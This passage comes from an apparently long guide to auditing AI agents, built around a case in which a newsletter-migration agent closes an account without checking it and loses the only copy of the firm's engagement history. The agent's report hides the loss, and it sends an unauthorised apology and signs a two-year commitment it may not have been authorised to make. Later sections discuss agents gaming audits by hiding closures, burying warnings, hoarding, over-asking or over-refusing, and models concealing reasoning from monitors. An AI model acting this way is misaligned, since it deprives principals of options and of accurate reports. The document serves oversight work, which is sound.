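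Contingent valuation asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as an unspoilt coastline. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), William Desvousges, Reed Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have answered according to how strongly they felt about the issue, with little regard for the number of birds. Someone at the newsletter firm might likewise name the same figure for one lost year of data as for five.

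After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a US government agency asked a panel of economists and other researchers whether such surveys were good enough for assessing damages. Kenneth Arrow, Robert Solow and colleagues concluded in their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) that careful surveys could provide a starting point. They recommended asking what people would pay, because asking what they would accept as compensation tends to produce higher figures.

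A reviewer could ask a similar firm that still uses its old provider whether it would rather have its engagement history or $2,000. Varying the sum would show roughly how much the firm values the history. The reviewer should also compare the principal's claim with its conduct. If the principal says it lost $20,000 but turned down a $3,000 survey that would have served the same purpose, the claim is doubtful. A principal that expects the agent's developer to pay also has a reason to exaggerate.

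### Uses of an unknown kind

All these methods work best when people know what kind of use to expect. A newsletter firm may not know whether it will need its history, but other firms have used such data to win back readers or attract advertisers. A reviewer can find out how often firms do this and use that rate as the probability that this firm would need its history.

Sometimes nobody at the time could have described even the kind of use an option would later have. Naval officers in the eighteenth century kept logbooks to navigate and to account for their voyages. Climate researchers now use the wind and weather observations in them to reconstruct past climates. Nobody then could have put a sensible probability on that use, and a clerk deciding whether to burn old logbooks could not have learned of it even by asking every captain in the navy.

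Inventing a probability for an unknown use would be a mistake. If a reviewer puts a 1% chance on such a use being worth $1 million, the archive is worth $10,000, but the 1% and the $1 million are both arbitrary. Minimising the worst possible regret, as an agent can do when it chooses which permissions to ask for, doesn't help either, because someone can always imagine a use valuable enough to justify keeping the archive. The same argument would justify keeping every spam email the firm ever received.

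A reviewer can still ask how easily somebody could have kept what was deleted, whether another copy existed, and how many purposes it could have served. Raw records usually serve more purposes than summaries, because people can make new summaries from them. Even if nobody can say what the data was for, deleting the only copy of five years of raw data when an export would have taken ten minutes is therefore much harder to defend than deleting a duplicate chart.

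The firm's data retention policy may also help. If the firm had a policy of keeping original records for seven years, it had already decided that unforeseen uses were worth some expense, and the agent overrode that decision by deleting the records. If its policy was to delete readers' data after two years, it had decided that most of the archive was not worth the risk of keeping. If it had no policy, the reviewer should describe the possible loss in words and leave it out of the dollar total.

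## Separating a bad decision from bad luck

Suppose the newsletter agent had exported the engagement history before closing the old account, checked that the file opened, and saved it with the firm's storage company. If a fault at that company had destroyed the file and its backup a month later, the firm would have lost as much as it did in the original case, but it would have had little reason to criticise the agent.

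A reviewer therefore needs separate findings on loss and conduct, since either can be bad without the other. The loss is what the principal can no longer do. The question about conduct is whether the agent acted reasonably, given what it knew or could easily have checked at the time.

| | The principal lost an option | The principal lost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable conduct | The agent exports the history and tests the file, and a fault elsewhere destroys it | The agent exports the history, and the firm opens the file six months later |
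| Unreasonable conduct | The agent closes the account without looking at what it holds, and the provider purges the only copy | The agent deletes a folder of 3,000 files without opening it, and every file turns out to be a duplicate |

Reviewers are most likely to miss the reckless deletion of the duplicates, because nobody complains about it. If such deletions do harm one time in 20, a firm that investigates only losses will see 5% of them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines the same problem in language models that grade agents' work, namely whether they can detect a fault in the process when it leaves the final reply unchanged. A firm can look for the reckless deletions it missed by reviewing a random sample of deletions that caused no trouble.

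### How the outcome changes a reviewer's judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short descriptions of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description, while others also read that a particular outcome had occurred, though this was usually false.

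Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, participants rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after severe setbacks. Similarly, once the newsletter firm knows its history is gone, a menu item labelled "Engagement" looks like a warning that the agent ignored, though on the Thursday it may have been one of thirty items.

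Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. Another group had to guess the answers of students who hadn't learned the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. A reviewer who sincerely tries to disregard the outcome may therefore have little success.

Later reviews agree that the effect is real but moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it. Studies that tried to reduce the bias found effects just as large. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991)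 analysed 122 studies and called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 2004 result.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The case for hindsight bias rests on the larger body of studies.

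Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when everyone agrees on the risk. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision and others on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

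The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey ruled this out with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still gave better ratings to decisions that had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original experiment, and was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count. Experience doesn't remove the bias, since *Even seasoned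 pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) found that pilots show it too when they judge flying decisions.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey don't claim that outcomes are always irrelevant. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. Suppose careless agents lose data in 20% of migrations and careful ones in 2%. A reviewer who initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be careless or careful, and then learns only that data was lost, should put the probability that it was careless at about 91%.

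A loss is weaker evidence of carelessness when the record is more complete. If the log shows that the agent exported the history, opened the file and counted the entries, the reviewer already knows how careful it was, and the later loss adds almost nothing. The loss can also lead the reviewer to something they overlooked, such as an error message in the log, but they should then base the finding on that message, which the agent could have read at the time.

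### What a reasonable check would have cost

Courts often have to judge care after an accident. In the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken away from a pier in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to prevent this depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if

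B < PL

The rule for when an agent should ask its principal has the same form, with the cost of asking in place of B. Here, the precaution is to look through the old account before closing it and export anything that the migration hasn't copied. Assume that:

- looking through the account costs $2 in computing and time;
- an export, if needed, costs $50;
- there is a 20% chance that the account holds something the agent hasn't copied;
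- as in the earlier calculation of the archive's value, there is a 10% chance of a later use that would gain the firm $15,000.

The precaution costs 2 + 0.2 × 50 = $12 on average. The expected loss without it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 15,000 = $300. On these figures, closing the account without looking was unreasonable. Even if there was only a 60% chance that the old provider offered exports, the precaution would prevent an expected loss of $180, far more than it costs. With exports available, skipping the check would be reasonable only if the chance of finding uncopied data was below about one in 725.

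The formula can also show that an agent wasn't negligent. If the agent could have found the history only by paying a consultant $1,000 to examine the account, it could reasonably have declined, because the expected loss was $300. A reviewer who knows that the loss occurred may mistakenly set its probability at 1. This raises the expected loss to $15,000 and makes the decision not to hire the consultant look negligent.

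Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested this kind of mistake in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and asked others, who were told a flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent not to take it. Three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but a majority of those judging afterwards called the city negligent for not taking it. An attempt to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

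The figures in the formula are usually guesses, so a reviewer should try several values for each. The conclusion about the account holds even if the guesses are far off, because the check cost only $2. Reviewers may also not follow the formula unless someone makes them write the numbers down. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that people judging negligence give more weight to what others usually do than to what the Hand formula recommends, and that the language models it tested do so even more. A model reviewing an agent might therefore excuse it for skipping a $2 check because other agents skip it too.

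American company law is more lenient towards people whose job is to take risks. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a company's directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, a court won't penalise the directors for a decision that lost money. Judges are not business experts, and a bold decision that failed can look reckless afterwards.

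The rule doesn't protect directors who failed to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without studying the terms. They were liable for making the decision badly, even though the sale price was well above the market price of the shares.

A reviewer can use the Hand formula to judge whether the agent should have made a specific check it left out, and the business judgment rule to judge a choice between reasonable alternatives, such as prepaying for two years or paying monthly. If the newsletter agent had compared the plans, read the terms for leaving and estimated how long the firm would stay, the reviewer shouldn't fault the prepayment merely because the firm left early. Whether the agent had authority to make that choice is a separate question. The rule wouldn't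 excuse closing the account, because the agent hadn't found out what it held.

### Keeping the outcome from one reviewer

Since warnings and good intentions do so little, the safest remedy is for someone who doesn't know the outcome to judge the agent's conduct. The procedure for the newsletter case could run as follows.

1. Someone who won't judge the case freezes the record at the moment before the closing call. They keep the instruction, the messages, the permissions and the provider's terms as they stood that Thursday. They remove everything later, including the firm's complaint and any file name that gives the result away.
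2. They add other decisions to the file, such as importing the customer list, along with some from migrations that went well. A reviewer who receives only the account closure will guess that it went wrong.
3. The blinded reviewer writes down what could go wrong with each decision, how likely that is, which checks were worth making, and whether the agent acted reasonably.
4. Another reviewer, who knows the outcome, establishes what the firm lost and what it was worth, allowing for the tendency of owners to put too high a value on what they have lost.
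5. A third person puts the two findings side by side. The blinded reviewer then learns the outcome and may change the finding on conduct, but only by citing something in the frozen record that they had missed. The file keeps both versions.

Listing other outcomes that could have happened is worthwhile for reviewers who already know the actual one, but it may not always help. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of hindsight bias depends on how easily the known outcome or the alternatives come to mind. A reviewer who struggles to think of a sixth alternative may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable, so listing two or three plausible alternatives is probably enough.

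In a small firm, everybody may already know about the loss, so an outsider or a language model in a fresh session could do the blinded review.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model that replaces a human reviewer still needs to be blinded to the outcome. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Those models are now old, but Nakayashiki also tested 11 recent ones on a related mistake.

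Each model read about an earlier run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and both tools' success rates, then chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Six of the models showed a clear effect. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of ten percentage points or more.

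Some of those choices may have been sensible, because if failures can come in runs, a recent one may mean that the tool is broken. The effect was about 18 points when the record did not specify whether failures were independent, and about 4 points when it specified that they were. Still, a firm that stores audit findings in its agents' memory could teach them to abandon sound methods that happened to fail once.

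Nakayashiki also added an instruction to judge the decision only on what the agent had known, which lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction, which allowed the answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%, but neither instruction removed the effect.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. They gave GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B descriptions of 520 decisions, such as loan applications, that mentioned the person's race and gender. They then measured how much each answer differed from the model's answer without those details. GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, and by 9.24 when it was asked to answer as if it didn't know the details.

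The models did much better when they could consult a fresh copy of themselves that saw only the redacted description. Christian and Mazor didn't test knowledge of outcomes, and neither model is recent. But withholding the outcome takes almost no effort, so a reviewer has little reason to rely on an instruction to ignore it instead.

*Counsel* (2026) shows that blinded review is practical on a larger scale. A model grades each step of an agent's run using the information the agent had at that step, without seeing later steps. But redaction may fail for famous incidents. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes how models learn both events and their outcomes from training data, so a model that appears to forecast an outcome may be recalling it. A model trained on news reports from 2026 might recognise the PocketOS deletion even with the names removed.

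Asking a model whether the outcome influenced it isn't a reliable safeguard. Marioriyad and Rohban (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers with irrelevant labels. Both models favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and neither acknowledged the labels in its reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) counts a judge as faithful if it either ignores the cue or admits that the cue changed its verdict. A firm can test its reviewing model by giving it the same record in two separate sessions, once with a good ending and once with a bad one. If the ratings of conduct regularly differ, the model is biased by the outcome.

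### What a reasoning trace can show

A reasoning trace that mentions the engagement history shows that the agent knew of it, but not necessarily that it foresaw the loss. A general remark such as "this may cause data loss" is weak evidence of foresight, especially if the agent writes it before every deletion. The reviewer can check whether it does by reading the agent's traces from harmless runs.

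A trace that doesn't mention the risk is harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Suppose an agent that has noticed the engagement history mentions it in its trace 25% of the time, and an agent that hasn't noticed it never does. If the reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent had noticed the history, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers that chance only to about 43%. This figure is only illustrative, because newer models may report more or less of their reasoning, and using a hint in a quiz differs from deleting data.

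Reasoning traces are more informative when the model needs them to complete the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models have difficulty hiding their reasoning on tasks too complex to do without writing it out. Closing an account takes a single call and very little reasoning, so a model could easily do it without mentioning the risks in its trace.

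*GroundEval* (2026) avoids the problem by evaluating what an agent observably did rather than its private reasoning. A reviewer can often do the same. If the log shows that the agent loaded the provider's page before the closure, and that the page listed "Engagement history: 5 years", then the agent had access to that information. Whether it foresaw the loss matters less in that case, because a careful agent would have acted on the information. The trace still helps distinguish an agent that overlooked the history from one that knew about it and went ahead.

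### A careful human or the same model, prompted to check

The reviewer also has to decide how much foresight to expect from the agent. One standard is what a careful human doing the same job would have foreseen, which resembles the "reasonable person" test in negligence law.

But an agent's abilities differ from a person's. It can read forty pages of a provider's terms in seconds, whereas an employee might need an hour. If that hour is worth $60, having the employee read the terms costs perhaps a few hundred times as much as having the agent do it. Under the Hand formula, the agent should therefore make many checks that a busy employee could reasonably skip. However, a longtime employee may know that the marketing team relies on the history, while the agent could learn this only if someone told it or left the information in a file. The fairest version of this standard therefore compares the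 agent with a careful person who has the same speed, access and information.

The other standard is what the same model can do when prompted to check. The reviewer reruns the agent from just before it closed off the option, adding an instruction to state what the call will destroy and whether another copy exists. If the model identifies the engagement history in 18 of 20 attempts, it could evidently detect the problem.

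The wording of the prompt can reintroduce hindsight into this test. "Did you check for engagement history?" gives away the answer, and nobody would have thought to ask it at the time. Someone who doesn't know about the loss should write the prompt, and it should be general enough for a firm to attach to every destructive call.

Suppose the model finds the history when prompted but didn't look for it unprompted. That ability doesn't excuse the failure to look, but it suggests a simple remedy, since one more sentence in the agent's instructions might have saved the data. If the model misses the history even when prompted, but a careful person would have found it, a reminder won't help. The closure was still unreasonable by the standard the firm was entitled to expect, and the firm shouldn't let that model close accounts unsupervised.

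Reviewers shouldn't judge a weak model's conduct more leniently just because it couldn't notice the risk. A careful person is therefore the better standard for judging the closure, while the prompted rerun helps explain why it happened.

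## Combining the findings into a verdict

The reviewer of the newsletter case now has separate findings on what the firm lost, what it had authorised and what the agent could have foreseen. It's tempting to add them up. Suppose the firm stays with the new provider for two years. Prepaying then saved it $2,400, closing the old account saved $600 in fees over six months, and the lost history was worth $1,500 when the agent acted:

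2,400 + 600 − 1,500 = +1,500

The agent seems to have left the firm $1,500 better off. But if the firm turns out to have had a profitable use for the history, the loss is $15,000 and the total is −$12,000. If the use stays uncertain and the firm leaves the new provider at month 6, the total is −$5,700. The agent did the same things in all three cases. The totals leave out the apology because nobody has put a dollar value on it.

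A single total also lets a gain in one area offset a loss in another. The firm might welcome a discount, but it never agreed to give up its records to get one.

The findings serve different purposes, so the reviewer should keep them separate. The size of the loss determines how much there is to compensate. Authority and foresight determine whether anyone was at fault, and recoverability determines how quickly somebody has to act. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of incident databases, which can apply several schemes at once because a scheme for causes and a scheme for harms serve different purposes.

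### One line for each closure

The record should have one line per closure, with seven entries and a finding. For the newsletter case, six months after the move, the entries about the loss are:

| Closure | Recoverable? | Baseline | Size, with range | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 for the migration | No | Doing nothing | $2,400, or $0 against a competent human | The firm |
| 24-month term | Perhaps, through a legal right to a refund | Monthly plan | From $4,800 lost to $2,400 saved | The firm |
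| Announcement | No, but a second email could correct it | The same run without it | Little or nothing | The firm |
| Apology | No | The same email without it | No price; trivial or serious, depending on what the "problems" were | The firm, and any customers it worried |
| Engagement history | With the old provider's help until day 30; no known way since | Leaving the old account open | 3 to 4 of 12 later tasks; worth $1,500 at the time, and up to $15,000 if the use is real | The firm |
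| Silence about the history | No | The same run with a full report | The chance of getting the history back within 30 days | The firm |

The entries about the agent's reasons are:

| Closure | Authority | Foreseeable? | Gained in exchange | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 for the migration | Yes | Yes, and intended | A working newsletter, a day early | Authorised |
| 24-month term | Doubtful | Yes, from the provider's terms | A fixed price, and a $2,400 discount if the firm stays | Defensible only if leaving was unlikely |
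| Announcement | Probably implied | Yes | Customers know about the move | Arguably part of the task |
| Apology | None | Yes | Nothing known | Unauthorised disclosure |
| Engagement history | None | Yes, with a $12 precaution | $100 a month in fees | Unnecessary and cheap to avoid |
| Silence about the history | None | Yes, with the same precaution | Nothing | The report should have given the loss and the deadline |

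The silence has its own line because it closed a different option, the chance to ask for the history back. Both lines concern the same archive, so anyone working out compensation should count its value only once.

Some entries are more certain than others. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that marks each label as "known" or "potential", and the same marks would suit this record. The entry that the agent didn't export the history would be marked "known", while the entry that the old provider offered exports would be marked only "potential".

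Sidhu and colleagues also suggest letting reporters fill in some difficult entries later, including whether anyone can remedy the harm. That is sensible for a report to a regulator, but an option audit needs at least a guess on the first day. If the firm had waited for a confident answer about the archive, the provider would have purged it.

The entry on authority usually takes the most work. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) examines three incidents in which agents destroyed something, including the Replit deletion. In each, the destructive act is on record, but no single document shows what authorised it, so the reviewer has to piece that together from the instructions, messages and permissions. For the entry on foresight, *Diviner* (2026) warns that incident reports often mix what people knew during the incident with what they learned later. This entry should include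 only facts that the agent could have found by that Thursday.

### The verdict, and how easily it changes

The agent did the job, and the firm had authorised the migration and probably the announcement. The agent should have asked before committing the firm for two years. The commitment was still a good bet if the chance that the firm would leave at month 6 was below one third, or below about 11% if the provider would have offered the same discount later. The agent apologised for "past data problems" without permission. Its worst failures were closing the account without checking what was in it and then reporting only "old account closed", which kept the firm from acting before the purge.

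The reviewer can test this verdict by changing one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had said it wanted to try the provider for six months | The prepayment becomes indefensible | All the other findings |
| The firm had asked for the lowest price over two years | The prepayment becomes authorised | All the other findings |
| The firm had asked for the apology | The apology becomes authorised | All the other findings |
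| The old provider offered no exports | Saving the history costs $100 a month instead of $50 once | The agent should have asked before closing the account |
| The firm had told the agent to close the account | The closure becomes authorised | The loss of the history does not |
| An employee had exported the history in the spring | The firm loses almost nothing | The agent was just as careless |
| The agent had reported the missing history and the purge date | Much of the responsibility for what followed moves to the firm | The agent should have checked before the closure |

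The reviewer should treat the finding on the prepayment as tentative, because one sentence from the firm can reverse it in either direction. None of the changes in the table reverses the finding that the agent should have looked before it closed the account.

Changing one fact at a time can miss the combined effect of several. If the firm had ordered the closure and the old provider had offered no exports, the agent couldn't have saved the history without going back to the firm. Its main fault would then be giving no warning.

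### Thresholds for action

| Action | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| No fault | The principal authorised the closure, or a careful agent could not have foreseen the loss, and the agent reported what it had done |
| Correct the instructions | The agent read an unclear instruction in a reasonable way that the principal didn't intend |
| Narrow the permissions | A cheap check or question would have prevented the loss, and the agent could cause it again |
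| Compensate | A loss remains after attempts at recovery, and someone other than the loser is responsible for it |
| Withdraw the agent | The agent knowingly hid a closure, ignored an explicit prohibition, or repeated a fault after a correction |

A firm can take several of these actions at once. The newsletter firm should say in future instructions how long it is willing to commit to a supplier. It should also stop the agent from closing accounts or writing to customers without approval. Depending on the contract, the agent's supplier may owe compensation for the archive. If a good substitute exists, the compensation would be at most roughly what the substitute costs.

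Whether to withdraw the agent depends on what it knew. If its reasoning trace shows that it had seen the history, expected the purge and decided not to mention either, the firm shouldn't use it for this work again. If it never looked, narrower permissions are probably enough.

The firm may later want to give the permissions back. If the agent completes 60 test migrations on isolated copies and reports every loss, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, that limit falls to about 1%. The number of tests needed depends on how much harm one failure would do.

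Someone also has to work out which part of the system to fix. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) defines the root cause as the first point at which a run departs from a correct one. A failure in the model can guide its training, while a failure in the surrounding software means that software needs to change. If the newsletter agent read "Engagement history: 5 years" and closed the account anyway, the developer has a training problem. If the software cut off the page above that line, a better model might have made the same mistake. According to the paper, language models also tend to settle on a plausible cause before searching all the evidence, so a person should check a model's diagnosis.

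### How this compares with incident reviews

Software companies review their failures in postmortems, which are written records of an incident, its causes and the follow-up work. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require one. Common triggers include any data loss, and anyone with a stake in an event can also request a postmortem. Senior engineers then check whether the draft examines the cause deeply enough and whether the planned fixes are appropriate. An option audit needs similar triggers, such as any account closure or any message to more than 100 people, because otherwise nobody will look until someone complains.

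Google's postmortems are "blameless", meaning the writers assume everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* explains why Etsy, an online marketplace, also does this. Engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how people really work and the same failure becomes more likely. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but offers no comparison with a company that works differently.

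Auditors can't assume that the agent did the right thing with what it knew, because an option audit has to determine whether it did. They can still protect the people involved by making that assumption about them. The employee who wrote the newsletter agent's instruction may be the only person who knows what "move the newsletter" was supposed to include, and they're more likely to explain it if they don't expect to lose their job.

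Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for finding out why an agent caused harm. They look for three kinds of causes:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague instruction or excessive access.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice.

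The newsletter agent may have failed to observe the history, or observed it without understanding that closing the account would start a countdown to deletion. A more prominent warning on the account page might fix the first problem, but it wouldn't fix the second. Ezell and colleagues say these categories don't imply a human-like mind.

Their method explains causes, while an option audit also judges whether the principal had permitted the loss and what the lost option was worth. They also start from incidents that cause harm as the OECD defines it, which includes injury, violations of rights and damage to property. Losing the history might count as damage to property, but being tied to a supplier for two years would hardly count as harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower still, so the newsletter firm would not have to report anything under the Act.

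*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) uses a more recent protocol to identify what hid a failure. It analyses 22 incidents in one working agent system, each with a period when something was wrong but every automated indicator looked normal. For each incident, the investigators identify a trigger, an amplifier that spread the damage and a concealer that kept people from noticing. In the newsletter case, the trigger was the closing call, the amplifier was the provider's automatic purge, and the concealer was the report. Without the concealer, the firm would have had 30 days to recover its data, even if the agent had made the same mistake.

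Many events that deserve a review cause no harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents. In 336 of them, an agent built on a generative model took the action, and the registry records actual harm in 81 of those, or 24%. The true share may be quite different, because the registry covers only events that somebody chose to publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies whether to include near misses as one of the choices for anyone who sets up a reporting system.

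The choice of reviewer also matters, because an agent's developer has an interest in blaming the instructions and the firm has an interest in blaming the agent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Such an agency would probably be too busy with serious accidents to investigate minor cases such as a lost newsletter archive.

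An insurer is a more realistic investigator for a small firm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers encourage or provide thorough investigations, which would also examine how the agent's interface affected the user's understanding of what the agent could do. If the newsletter agent's control panel had shown a green tick beside "old account closed", the panel's designer would share responsibility for the firm's silence.

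### What agents may learn from repeated audits

If developers train agents on thousands of these verdicts, the agents may learn to get good verdicts without serving their principals better. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained agents on audits like this one, so the evidence for this comes from related cases.

The most obvious risk is delay, because an agent that loses points for every closure can avoid losing any by doing nothing. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar effect in ordinary training, where rewarding models for refusing harmful requests can make them refuse too much. In its simulated shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges. The remedy is to penalise only unauthorised closures and to count a missed deadline as a closure. If the newsletter agent had hesitated until Saturday, the firm would have lost the option of having its newsletter moved by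 Friday.

An agent might also ask too many questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs. A rule that required approval for every call that changes something would have interrupted the user 1,895 times. Their own rule, which also depends on what the agent has already read, would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. If each interruption costs $5 of a manager's time, that is about $8 per task.

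A rule limited to severe actions would have cut the interruptions to 1,087. But in 29 other runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent, it would have stopped only nine of the harmful actions, while the rule covering every change would have stopped 18. Fixed rules decided when to interrupt, so these figures don't show that audits would teach an agent to ask more.

Firms can cause the same problem by adding a rule after every failure. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident, repairs what it can and writes a rule to prevent a repetition. Such a rule is useful when nobody can repair the damage, but a firm that adds 50 rules in a year may end up with an agent that stops at every step. Each rule should have an expiry date, when someone compares the losses it prevented with the interruptions it caused. Developers can also penalize the agent for each question, so that it benefits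 from asking only when the answer is in real doubt and the stakes are high enough.

Hoarding is harder to detect, because a hoarding agent may look careful. It could refuse to spend money, keep every file or hold on to passwords in case somebody needs them. Ezell and colleagues list accidentally rewarding resource acquisition as a possible side effect of training. In the Sushi gridworld, some agents kept a dish from the person who was about to eat it. Both make it plausible that audits would make agents hoard, though neither is direct evidence of it.

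The remedy is to lower the agent's score by what the principal pays for the options the agent keeps open. The old newsletter account cost $100 a month, and its history was worth $1,500 at the time of the move. After 15 months, the fees would exceed that value, so an agent scored this way has a reason to export the data and close the account. Access that the agent keeps for itself shouldn't count as an option for the principal.

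Developers should also credit the agent for options it opens, or it will learn only to avoid losses. They should credit only options the principal could plausibly want, judged from a list written before the job. This credit shouldn't cancel an unauthorised closure.

Hiding closures is the most serious of these risks. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led some of them to hide what they were doing. Those penalties were based on the models' reasoning text, so developers should avoid training on the text that reviewers use as evidence. An audit that penalises only the closures it discovers gives agents a similar reason to hide them.

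The size of the penalty for hiding should depend on how often reviewers discover hidden closures. Let L be the penalty for a closure that the agent reports, and mL the penalty for one that it hides and a reviewer finds. If reviewers find a share d of the hidden closures, hiding one costs the agent dmL on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper if

m > 1/d

If the firm discovers hidden closures only when they do harm, and one in 20 does, the penalty for hiding a closure must be more than 20 times the penalty for a reported one. If the firm also compares inventories after a random sample of jobs, and so finds a quarter of the hidden closures, more than four times is enough. Halving the penalty for reported closures also halves the penalty required for hiding them. But the penalty for a reported closure must still exceed what the agent gains from it, or the agent will learn to delete freely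 and confess.

If omissions carry a high penalty, an agent could protect itself by listing 200 trivial changes with the one that matters in the middle. Reviewers should therefore treat a buried warning as an omission. An adequate report from the newsletter agent would have begun, "I did not copy your engagement history. The old provider will delete it in 30 days."

The firm also needs ways to find closures without relying on the agent or automated alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents at generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3%. A customer who asks what "past data problems" means may be the first to notice that something went wrong.

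### Options that ought to be closed

Some options should be closed. A former employee shouldn't be able to log in, and PocketOS would have been better off without the forgotten token that let an agent delete its database. If a reader asks the newsletter firm to erase their data and is legally entitled to that, the firm should no longer be able to read it.

When the task is to erase data, the reviewer should compare the outcome with a complete erasure and count any data still accessible as a failure. Suppose an agent deletes a reader's details from the live account but leaves them in three backups. An audit that counted only lost options would score the agent well for keeping the data recoverable, although it failed at the task. To check for this, the reviewer should have someone try to find the data in every place the firm controls.

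The agent shouldn't decide by itself which options to eliminate. Five years of click data may well be a privacy risk, but the firm had the right to decide whether the data's uses outweighed that risk. When the duty to erase is unclear, the agent can block access to the data and ask its principal, since access is easy to restore. When the principal or the law has clearly ordered the erasure, asking again only prolongs the privacy risk.

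A retention policy can also reduce the loss that the reviewer counts. If the newsletter firm had a rule to delete reader data after two years, it should already have deleted three of the five years of data in the old account. The reviewer should count only the remaining two years as lost, and record separately that the firm had broken its own rule before the agent started work.

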